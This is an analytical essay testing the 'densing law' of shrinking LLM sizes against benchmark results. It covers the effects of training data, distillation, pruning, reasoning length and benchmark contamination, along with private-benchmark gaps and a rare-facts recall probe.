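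Zhang and colleagues also estimated the scores that the best 13B models could reach at the start and end of their data, which run from 2022 to March 2026. These scores rose from 3% to 94% on hard MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Dividing each rise in log-odds by the effect of model size in the late period gives a doubling time of roughly four months for MATH and eight for MMLU-Pro. This conversion is crude because size mattered much less in the early data, but it suggests that an average over benchmarks combines quite different rates.

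### The forecast for December 2026

Xiao and colleagues expected the law to hold "for a considerable period", and enough time has passed to test this. The journal version's data end in April 2025, when Qwen Team released Qwen3. By 5 December 2026, 19 months later, the law implies a 45-fold fall in size at 3.5 months per halving, or 57-fold at 3.3 months. A base model with 0.6B to 0.7B parameters should then match Qwen3-32B.

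*IronLLM* (September 2026) comes close to a direct test. It introduces a 0.6B base model and compares it with other small base models under the same conditions. The law implies that the parameter count needed for the same performance fell about 26-fold between April 2025 and September 2026, so a 0.6B model should match an April 2025 model of about 16B. The table therefore also includes Qwen3-14B.

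| Test | Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | Qwen3-14B, April 2025 | Qwen3-0.6B, April 2025 | IronLLM-0.6B, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 83.6% | 81.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5% | 61.0% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| BBH | 87.4% | 81.1% | 41.5% | 38.8% |
| MATH | 61.6% | 62.0% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| MBPP | 78.2% | 73.4% | 37.0% | 30.0% |

The first two columns come from Qwen Team and the last two from *IronLLM*. The difference in testers hardly matters here, because their scores for Qwen3-0.6B are within two points of each other on all five tests.

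The new model performs about as well as Qwen3-0.6B, the old model of its own size, and far worse than Qwen3-14B. On MMLU, its lead over Qwen3-0.6B is about what 14% more parameters would give, judging by the gap between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. On the five benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, it averages 36.3%, compared with 38.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and MiniCPM5-1B, average 33.3% and 29.9%, so Qwen3-0.6B has the highest average of these four models although it is the oldest.

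Differences in training may explain part of the shortfall. IronLLM's developers used about a sixth as much training text as Qwen Team, and they deliberately limited instruction-style data, which they found can raise a base model's scores. The MiniCPM5-1B checkpoint predates the last part of its training. But the law is about the best model available, and these differences would have to offset a gain of more than 20-fold to explain the whole shortfall.

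*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar result for November 2026. Its 0.3B base model beats three others of similar size, but Qwen3-0.6B has a higher average over 11 benchmarks and leads by 10 points on a corrected version of MMLU. Among these models, the size needed to match Qwen3-0.6B's average had not halved in 19 months.

Very small models may be a harsh test of the law. The densest models of 2024 had 4B to 9B parameters, and a 0.6B model may have too few parameters for what some benchmarks require. Li, for instance, found no measurable gain over time in factual recall at a fixed size. If small models are limited in this way, the law fails because density depends on size, even if density continues to grow in larger models.

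Larger base models have improved. *No Second Run* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models with about 30B total and 3B active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 61.5% on MMLU-Pro, and the newer Nemotron-3.5-Lightning scores 69.1%, slightly more than the 68.2% that Qwen Team reported for the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Measured against the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, density at this size rose about eightfold in at most 19 months, doubling about every six months.

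That is substantial progress, but the law implies about 40-fold. The estimate also depends on one benchmark and on reference models of only two sizes. The same scores look less impressive next to Qwen3-32B, which had already reached 65.5% with 32B parameters. The newer 30B models beat it by only a few points.

This evidence doesn't rule out a 0.6B base model that matches Qwen3-32B, since developers don't publish base scores for every model. But the best MMLU-Pro score in *IronLLM*'s comparison is 39 points short, so a match would have to be far better than the best model found there.

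### What tuned models can show

Small models appear to fit the law much better when they are tuned to reason at length. Qwen reports 79.1% on MMLU-Pro for the tuned Qwen3.5-4B, far above the 65.5% of the Qwen3-32B base model. Because this compares a tuned model with a base model, it doesn't establish that the size needed for the same performance fell eightfold in under a year, as the law implies it should.

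Qwen3-8B is an example of why this comparison fails. Its base version scores 56.7% on MMLU-Pro. After DeepSeek tuned that version to reason at length, it scored 74.0% in Epoch AI's table, more than the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. The pre-training was the same, so the base model's density hadn't changed. Yet comparing the tuned 8B model with the 235B base model would suggest a 29-fold gain, equal to 17 months of progress under the densing law.

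It is easy to compare a base model with a tuned one by accident. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro scores of 50.6% for Qwen3-4B and 79.1% for Qwen3.5-4B, and labels both as tuned models. But Qwen Team reported 50.6% for the base version of Qwen3-4B, so the 28.5-point difference includes the effects of tuning and reasoning as well as any progress between generations.

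Comparing tuned models with each other instead shows how many parameters a user needs. The law's forecast held up well for a while on this measure, since the size needed to score 79% on MMLU-Pro halved every 3.3 months between April 2025 and March 2026. This could come from better base models, better tuning or longer answers, and we can't separate these causes using the scores.

Developers' summaries need the same care. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the tuned E2B model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. E2B still scores lower on MMLU-Pro, however. Over the 13 months between the two releases, the claimed match would mean that the number of parameters needed halved every 3.9 months, or every 5.4 months if E2B's embeddings are counted.

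The law forecast that a 4B base model would perform as well as Qwen3-32B in March 2026. Running the base version of Qwen3.5-4B on the five original benchmarks, under the conditions Qwen Team used for Qwen3-32B, would test that forecast. Small models still have a reasonable chance of passing at this size.

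## Separating better methods from more data, distillation and longer reasoning

When a small new model matches a large old one, its developers may have found a better way to train it, used far more text, taught it with the outputs of a larger model, or tuned it to write thousands of tokens before it answers. The cause can't be identified from scores and parameter counts alone. It matters for forecasts because each has its own costs and limits, though it hardly matters to someone who just wants a model that fits on a laptop.

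### More text per parameter

Longer training raises density even if the method stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had roughly 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. The table gives the ratios for some individual models, from Epoch AI's dataset *training tokens per parameter*.

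| Model | Date | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |

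Only part of this growth is overtraining. BLOOM was trained on much less text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, so the first part of the increase only corrected this shortfall. Mixture-of-experts designs also raise the ratio of text to active parameters, because few of their parameters are active. DeepSeek-V3 had no more text per total parameter than LLaMA-65B.

For small dense models, though, the increase in training data is large by any measure. Meta trained Llama-1 on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3, released 14 months later, on 15 trillion. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral AI, gives a figure of 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3. For Qwen3-8B, that is 4,500 tokens per parameter, or 225 times Chinchilla's ratio.

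Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to larger and better training datasets, citing the two Llama figures. Their density formula counts the gains from both, although only better data is an improvement in method, while more data is mainly a larger expense.

### An 8B model and a 1-trillion-token yardstick

If an 8B model were trained on 15 trillion tokens with exactly the same method as the reference family, a measure of method alone would give it a density of 1. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues can be used to calculate its density relative to reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens instead.

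The effective size N̂ is the size at which a reference model with 1 trillion tokens has the same loss as the 8B model:

A/N̂^α + B/D₀^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is 8 billion, D is 15 trillion and D₀ is 1 trillion. The irreducible loss E is on both sides, so it cancels. Let P = A/N^α be the loss that comes from having only 8B parameters, and let G = B/D₀^β − B/D^β be the loss that the extra 14 trillion tokens remove. Then

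N̂ = N × (P / (P − G))^(1/α)

The answer depends heavily on the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 training runs, which they reconstructed from a figure in the original paper. They also found more precise values of the original constants in comments in that paper's source file.

| | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit |
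| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| P, from 8B parameters | 0.1745 | 0.1778 | 0.1733 |
| Data term at 1 trillion tokens | 0.1793 | 0.1566 | 0.0850 |
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.0840 | 0.0724 | 0.0316 |
| G, from the extra tokens | 0.0953 | 0.0842 | 0.0535 |
| P / (P − G) | 2.20 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
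| Effective size | 82B | 53B | 23B |
| Density | 10.2 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

In the last column, for example, 0.1733 / (0.1733 − 0.0535) is 1.446. Raising that to the power 1/0.3478 gives 2.89, and multiplying by 8B gives 23B. So the model's density is about 3 or 10, depending on which constants are used, although its method is no better than the reference recipe.

The refit is more credible. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before finding the best constants. Their constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, yet they trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit implies about 20, in line with their two other methods.

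*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's advice on balancing parameters and data holds up well. The individual constants are still uncertain. The refit's value for B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half the value itself, though errors in B and β partly cancel, so the predicted losses are less uncertain than this suggests. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that even the usual grid of starting values for such fits is a rule of thumb.

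All three columns extrapolate far beyond the original training runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens. They also describe loss on ordinary text, while Xiao and colleagues measured loss on benchmark answers. The example shows how overtraining raises density, but it doesn't estimate Llama 3 8B's actual density.

### Overtraining and model size

Using a fixed reference also gives larger models higher densities. With the refit's constants and 15 trillion tokens for every model, the same method gives a density of 1.6 at 1B parameters, 2.0 at 3B, 2.9 at 8B and 21 at 70B. With the rounded constants, the 70B model has no effective size, because no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could match it, however large.

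Tsinghua University's core hypothesis of equal density at every size can't be exactly true under a formula of this kind with a fixed 1 trillion tokens. But the numbers above probably exaggerate the effect at large sizes, because the published densities don't show large models far ahead. Llama-3.1-405B was less dense than the best small models.

A LessWrong commenter on the paper by Xiao and colleagues raised a similar objection. The commenter argued that it is already hard for a model trained on 1 trillion tokens to match one trained on 18 trillion, and that a reference model would have to be very large to match one trained on 250 trillion. For an 8B model trained on 250 trillion tokens, the refit gives an effective size of 39B, while the rounded constants give about 1,000B.

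When developers publish their token counts, setting D₀ to the number of tokens the model was trained on, instead of 1 trillion, solves this problem. The 8B model in the example then has an effective size of 8B and a density of 1, and any density above 1 comes from something other than the amount of training text.

### How much of the trend is extra data?

For an 8B model that starts at 1 trillion tokens, a 3.1-fold increase in text raises the effective size 1.7-fold with the refit and 2.6-fold with the rounded constants. The densing law implies 11-fold to 12-fold growth a year. On a log scale, extra text would account for between a fifth and two fifths of that growth. The share should fall, since a second 3.1-fold increase raises the effective size only 1.5-fold with the refit. Even unlimited text would give the 8B model a density of only 7.

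Llama-1 also suggests that the amount of text isn't the main cause. Its density was below 0.1, although Meta trained its larger versions on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the density measure assumes for its reference models. Those reference models were trained on the corpus for MiniCPM-3-4B, a 2024 model, so the tenfold difference probably comes mostly from better text and better training methods. Density estimates are unreliable for models with such low scores, but that error probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

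A comparison between two base models gives more direct evidence. In Qwen Team's tests, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.6% on MMLU and 34.6% on MMLU-Pro, close to Llama 3 8B's 66.6% and 35.4%. Qwen2.5-3B came out five months later, which implies that the number of parameters needed for similar scores halved every 3.6 months. Extra training text can explain very little of this reduction. Qwen2.5-3B had up to 18 trillion training tokens, compared with Llama's 15 trillion, and took less than half the training compute because it is so much smaller.

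Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B, released seven months apart, also score about the same on MMLU-Pro (51.2% and 50.6%). Qwen3-4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5-14B. According to the refit, a 4B model trained on 36 trillion tokens should match a 4.4B model trained on 18 trillion, so the extra data explains almost none of the 3.5-fold difference in size.

These gains may come from training data rather than better algorithms. Qwen2.5-3B scored 42.6% on MATH, compared with 20.5% for the larger Llama 3 8B, possibly because Qwen Team trained it on much more mathematics. Larger models may also have generated some of the training text, which would make the training a form of distillation.

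### How distillation works

In ordinary training, the model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) also assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce those probabilities. The student's loss at each position is

loss = −Σ p(a) · ln q(a)

where the sum covers all tokens a, p(a) is the teacher's probability and q(a) is the student's. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. If a sentence reads "she poured the tea into a cup", ordinary training raises the probability of "cup". A teacher that assigns 60% to "cup" and 25% to "mug" also shows the student that "mug" would have been reasonable, so each token carries more information.

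A developer can also have the teacher write complete answers and train the student on that text. This works even without access to the teacher's probabilities, and DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models this way.

Distillation can improve small models substantially. Qwen Team got better scores by distilling its larger tuned models into small ones than by putting each small model through the full four-stage tuning process, and used a tenth of the GPU hours. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), distillation from an 8B teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to over 41% in 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240.

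In another experiment in the same paper, a 0.6B student outperformed its 8B teacher on a set of logic puzzles. The teachers in both experiments had been trained specifically for the task, so these results don't show that the students became better in general.

### A family of distilled models

Mistral AI made its Ministral 3 models from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B model. It first removed the layers and other parts that seemed least important (pruning), then trained the remaining 14B model to imitate the original (distillation). It then pruned the 14B model to 8B and the 8B model to 3B, distilling from the 24B model again each time.

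| Base model | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 81.0% | 79.3% | 55.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79.4% | 74.9% | 67.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76.1% | 68.1% | 62.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70.7% | 59.2% | 60.1% |

The 3B model keeps 87% of its parent's score on MMLU but only 75% on TriviaQA. All three smaller models beat the parent on MATH. One possible reason is the choice of teacher, since Mistral AI found that a tuned teacher gives the student much better mathematics and coding scores than a base teacher. A "base" model can therefore gain some of the benefits of tuning through distillation, so a density measure meant to exclude those benefits may still include some of them.

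*Ministral 3* reports that its models needed between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Ministral 3 14B performs close to Qwen3-14B, scoring 82.0% against Qwen3's 83.7% on a corrected version of MMLU and 67.6% against 62.0% on MATH. Because the student also benefits from all the text its parent was trained on, setting D₀ to the student's own token count would wrongly credit this result entirely to a better method.

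The teacher also has to process the student's training text. That takes about two operations per teacher parameter for each token, while training the student takes about six per student parameter. With a 24B teacher and an 8B student, these amounts are equal, so distillation doubles the compute per token. If the teacher already exists, distilling an 8B model on 3 trillion tokens still takes only about a sixth of the compute of training one on 36 trillion tokens without distillation.

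### Pruned models and density

The results for density are less encouraging. Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models with their originals. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B come from Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B come from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspect that the other four weren't trained enough after compression.

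*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a version of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B that NVIDIA made by removing whole layers from a larger model. After distillation on about 94 billion tokens, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which is 49% of the original model's score, and kept only 34% of the original's score on a coding test. These are poor results for a model with half the original's parameters.

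However, a compressed model can be less dense than its parent but still denser than an ordinary model of its own size. With a fixed yardstick, small models may also get lower densities than large ones made in the same way, as in the calculation with 3B and 8B models above. A fairer test of compression is to compare the compressed model with one of the same size trained from scratch.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of pruning from that of more training data. They trained an 8B model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5B parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models with the same final design from scratch, either on those 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average scores on eight tests for four of the methods.

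| What the method removes | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Pruning is clearly better than training a small model on only 50 billion tokens. When the small model is trained on all 250 billion, the differences are between one and two points, and each method is sometimes ahead. The pruned models also had more compute behind them. Including the training of the 8B parent, the whole process took about 1.6 times as much compute as training a 4.5B model on 250 billion tokens. When Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the parameters, the advantage of pruning over the 50-billion-token models nearly vanished.

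Removing individual weights gave the best scores, but this only sets them to zero, and the tables that hold them stay the same size. Xu and colleagues count only the nonzero weights as parameters. On ordinary hardware, the pruned model runs hardly any faster than the original, so this count overstates its efficiency for users.

### Why distillation depends on larger models

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied distillation in models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student had limited text or compute and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough text, ordinary training did at least as well. When they counted the compute needed to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gave the better model.

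Distillation therefore mostly lets developers get more out of money already spent on a large model. A company that trains a large model anyway can then produce small ones cheaply. If companies stopped improving their largest models, they could still distil existing teachers more thoroughly, but progress from distillation would probably slow down. Forecasters who extend the recent decline in parameter counts should state that they assume continued progress in large models.

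A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Mistral AI saw the same effect in pre-training, where a 24B-parameter teacher gave better results than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3. The stronger teacher did help in later tuning, however.

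### Longer reasoning

Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base version of that model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 62% with the same number of parameters. It generates many more tokens per question because it reasons at length before it produces a final answer.

Two other 33B reasoning models, s1-32B and QwQ-32B, scored 59.6% and 59%, so the improvement isn't unique to DeepSeek's model. But it does depend on the test, and DeepSeek's tuning raised the score only from 70% to 74% on MMLU-Pro, where broad knowledge matters more.

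Reasoning can also halve the parameters needed for a given score without any progress in pre-training. DeepSeek's 15B model, built on Qwen2.5-14B, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, slightly more than the 33B Qwen2.5-32B had scored in September 2024. That gives a halving time of 3.7 months, but Qwen had released both Qwen2.5 models within two days of each other, so the whole gain came from tuning and longer answers.

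DeepSeek's models combine distillation with longer reasoning, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. Varying the amount of reasoning in a single model measures the effect of reasoning separately. For example, gpt-oss-20b's AIME scores are very different at low and high effort. Qwen3 also lets users switch reasoning off or set a token limit for it. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts an instruction to answer based on the reasoning so far.

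Labels such as "instruct" and "reasoning" don't reliably control for the length of a model's reasoning. In one experiment, Mistral AI added long reasoning examples to the tuning data of its ordinary chat models. The more it added, the better the models did on science and mathematics tests, but their answers also began to include second-guessing and backtracking that don't suit a chat model. A tester should therefore record the average number of tokens per answer for every model.

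### Density by inference compute

For reasoning models, Xiao and colleagues propose defining density as the inference compute of a reference model that matches the model's performance, divided by the model's own inference compute. Inference compute is the arithmetic a model does to answer, roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens per answer.

Suppose a 33B reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens per answer, and a 130B reference model gets the same score with 500. (These numbers are invented.) The reasoning model's density by parameters is 130/33, or 3.9. But it uses about 530 trillion operations per answer, compared with 130 trillion for the reference model, so its density by inference compute is 0.25. To match the reference model's compute, it would have to get the same score with about 2,000 tokens per answer.

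Both densities are useful. At 4 bits per parameter, the 33B model needs about 17 GB of memory and fits on a 32 GB graphics card, while the 130B model needs 65 GB and doesn't. But at 50 tokens per second, the 33B model would take 160 seconds to write 8,000 tokens. Someone with one card and plenty of time would care about the first density, while a company that pays for every operation would care about the second.

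Xiao and colleagues left the details for future work. The main difficulty is that a reference model that can't reason at length may never match the scores of good reasoning models, whatever its size, but if it can, someone has to decide how long its answers should be. The fairest rule is probably to use the combination of size and answer length that reaches the score with the least compute. That would require a new family of reference models tuned to reason, and their results would depend on how well they were tuned.

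Until such a family exists, comparing two real models directly is easier. A tester can run both at several reasoning limits, plot their scores against compute per answer, and see which scores higher at the compute the user has available.

### When to control for each factor

The right adjustments depend on what the estimate is for.

| Purpose | Amount of training text | Distillation | Reasoning tokens |
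| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a model that fits in memory | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore if slow answers are acceptable |
| Estimating speed or running costs | Ignore | Ignore | Control |
| Forecasting future model sizes | Model separately | State what happens to large models | Control |
| Measuring progress in training methods | Control | Exclude, or count the teacher's cost | Control |

The amount of training text and the use of distillation matter to anyone who plans to train a model. A 3B model that matches last year's 8B model is cheap to run, but it may have needed ten times as much training text, or distillation from a parent model that few organisations could afford. People who only use the model can ignore both, because the developer has already paid for them and the model takes the same memory however its developer made it.

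The cleanest evidence of progress in training methods comes from comparing base models that were trained on similar numbers of tokens, without a teacher model, and tested in the same way. Such comparisons are becoming harder to find. Developers often don't say how much of their training text came from other models, so a model described as trained "from scratch" may have had a teacher too.

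## Checking the gain on private tests and on factual recall

Most of the estimates so far rely on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download. Developers may train a model on those questions by accident, or give it a lot of practice on similar ones. Either can raise the model's score, and so its apparent density, by more than it improves the model's other abilities. One check is to use private or newly written questions. Another is to ask about rare facts, which a model can't work out if it hasn't stored them.

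### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions get into training data mainly because people copy them onto websites that developers then collect. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 MMLU questions and judged 13.8% of them contaminated. They estimate that this adds 3.0 to 5.4 points to scores, depending on the subject. Simple arithmetic gives a similar gain of 4.8 points for a model that would score 65% unaided and has memorised the answers to 13.8% of the questions, since 65 + 0.138 × 35 = 69.8%.

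Deliberate training on a test can add much more. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary reasoning examples mixed with three copies each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, it also beat a version tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

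Most public models look far less contaminated than that. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026; a different Xiao from the densing law's) compared models' scores on original questions with their scores on paraphrases, because a model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. The paper first tried the method on Llama 2 7B models that other researchers had tuned on the test questions, and found a gap of 18.7 points. Models tuned only on a benchmark's official training questions had no such gap.

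Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The typical gap was zero, and 95% of gaps were no larger than 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. The models ranked in almost the same order on paraphrased questions as on the originals (a rank correlation of 0.997), and in a similar order on newly written questions (0.972).

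The table converts these gaps into density, using the invented curve from the worked example and a model whose true score is 65%.

| Points added by contamination | Apparent rise in effective size | Equivalent progress at 3.3 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.1 months |
| 4.8 | 1.4-fold | 1.5 months |
| 10.8 | 2.2-fold | 3.8 months |
| 18.7 | 5.5-fold | 8.1 months |

Contamination inflates a growth rate only if newer models gain more from it than older ones. The 47 models include both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a large advantage for the newer models would have changed the ranking. This is fairly good evidence that contamination didn't create the early part of the density trend.

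It doesn't cover the models of 2025 and 2026, and there are signs that contamination increases. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles earlier checks of models with 7B to 9B parameters. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another in various languages, the checks found no contamination in Llama 2 7B, the first Mistral 7B or the first Gemma 7B. They found it in all seven of the newer models. (The table combines several studies, so differences in method may explain part of this.)

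Contamination can also favour the large model in a comparison. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that contamination has a greater effect on larger models because they can memorise more text word for word. If a new 4B model and an old 70B model were trained on the same leaked questions, the 70B model would probably gain more, and the 4B model's density would be underestimated.

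### Practice with the test format

A developer who never sees a test's questions can still generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The programming exercises in MiniCPM-2.4B's tuning data probably raised its HumanEval score this way. This training makes a model better at one kind of task, but an average over a few benchmarks can make it look better in general.

Detecting this kind of training takes a test unlike the ones developers usually train for. Rewording the questions doesn't reveal it, because practice with school mathematics problems helps just as much with a reworded problem. New questions in the same format don't reveal it either. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, finds them unexpectedly strong on many benchmarks but very far behind on a few unusual ones, such as WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI-2,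 a set of abstract visual puzzles.

### The gap on private benchmarks

Ihle (2026), who runs WeirdML, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. In the analysis, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, Ihle set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 points. The gap at a threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. The analysis includes about 110 such gaps.

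Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index.

The difference may arise because open-model developers train harder for public tests or filter them out of their data less carefully, but the private benchmarks differ in other ways too. All the benchmarks that Ihle classes as reasoning tests are private, so the type of task may account for some of the difference. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Some of the private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which may have helped its models reach some thresholds early.

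The analysis also needed judgement, because few benchmarks include every model. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which thresholds to count, and people overruled it in some cases.

These figures cover open models of any size, and the best of those models have hundreds of billions of parameters. The figures don't measure how much a 4B model gains from public tests. If small open models gain as much as large ones, a small model that seems to match a closed model from a year ago really matches one from about 16 months ago. At the densing law's rate, capability density doubles slightly more than once in those four months.

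A steady head start of this kind wouldn't change the growth rate, just as leaks that help every model equally wouldn't. The public and private gaps followed a similar course, with a low point around January 2025 and a rise since then. That is mildly reassuring about the doubling time, but less so about any particular claim that a small model equals a larger one.

### A test of rare facts

Li designed the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to measure factual recall, which better training methods shouldn't improve much. The 1,400 questions cover facts that a model can't derive from other facts, such as the year a small museum opened. Most of the harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science publications. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, but it was little use for hard ones because about 82% of its suggestions fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever the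 prompt specified.

Li uses six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers. Each question goes in the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, but Li drops the question if a larger model gets it wrong. The hardest tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

| Tier | Smallest model that answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | The capital of Norway |
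| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B | The year the journal *Cancer* first appeared |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | None | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

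A model's score is the average of its accuracy in the seven tiers. In the July 2026 version of the paper, a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

Li compared 30 models with and without long reasoning and found that it added only 2.3 points on average. By comparison, DeepSeek's tuning added 15 points to Qwen2.5-32B's score on GPQA Diamond.

Small models that do well on other tests can do badly on Li's. Phi-3-mini came within about three points of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's 20-test average, but it scores 28.9% on Li's test, compared with 62.2% for GPT-3.5. The smallest open model of known size to beat GPT-3.5 in Li's results is Step-3.5-Flash, which has 197B parameters.

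### What the densing law would predict

Li fitted this equation to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log10(N) + β₂ · t

N is the total number of parameters in billions, and t is the release date in months. β₁ is the gain from a tenfold increase in size, and β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size.

If the densing law held for recall, a model released 3.5 months later would score like an older model with twice as many parameters. Doubling N adds log10(2), or 0.301, to log10(N), which raises accuracy by 0.301 × β₁. Spread over 3.5 months, that is

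β₂ = β₁ × 0.301 / 3.5

Without the date term, the fit gives β₁ = 0.1494, so it predicts a change of +0.0129 a month, or about 15 points a year. The measured change is +0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

With the date term included, β₁ is 0.1445. By the same formula, a gain of 0.0013 a month then means that density for rare facts doubles about every 33 months, or every 13 months at the upper end of the interval. The lower end is negative, so the data are also compatible with no growth.

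The equation has to include model size because newer models tend to be larger. A fit with the date alone gives +0.0095 a month, which could be mistaken for rapid progress. When Li also added terms for long reasoning and for mixture-of-experts designs, the date coefficient fell to +0.0007.

The paper gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ that a true rate of +0.0129 would produce such a result. That figure is too low, because the 100 entries aren't independent. Some are the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and many others share a developer and much of their training data. But the measured value is so far from the prediction that a more careful calculation probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

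Comparing models at a fixed score leads to the same conclusion without a regression. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, scores 43.8%. No smaller model in Li's results reaches that score, and Qwen3.5-9B, released almost two years later, gets 44.1%. Under the densing law, a model with about 50 million parameters should have matched Llama 3 8B by June 2026. Li tested few 2026 models smaller than 8B, so a 4B model that reaches 43.8% may exist. There is some progress at lower scores, where one of Mistral AI's 3B models gets 36.5%, about a point less than the original Mistral 7B.

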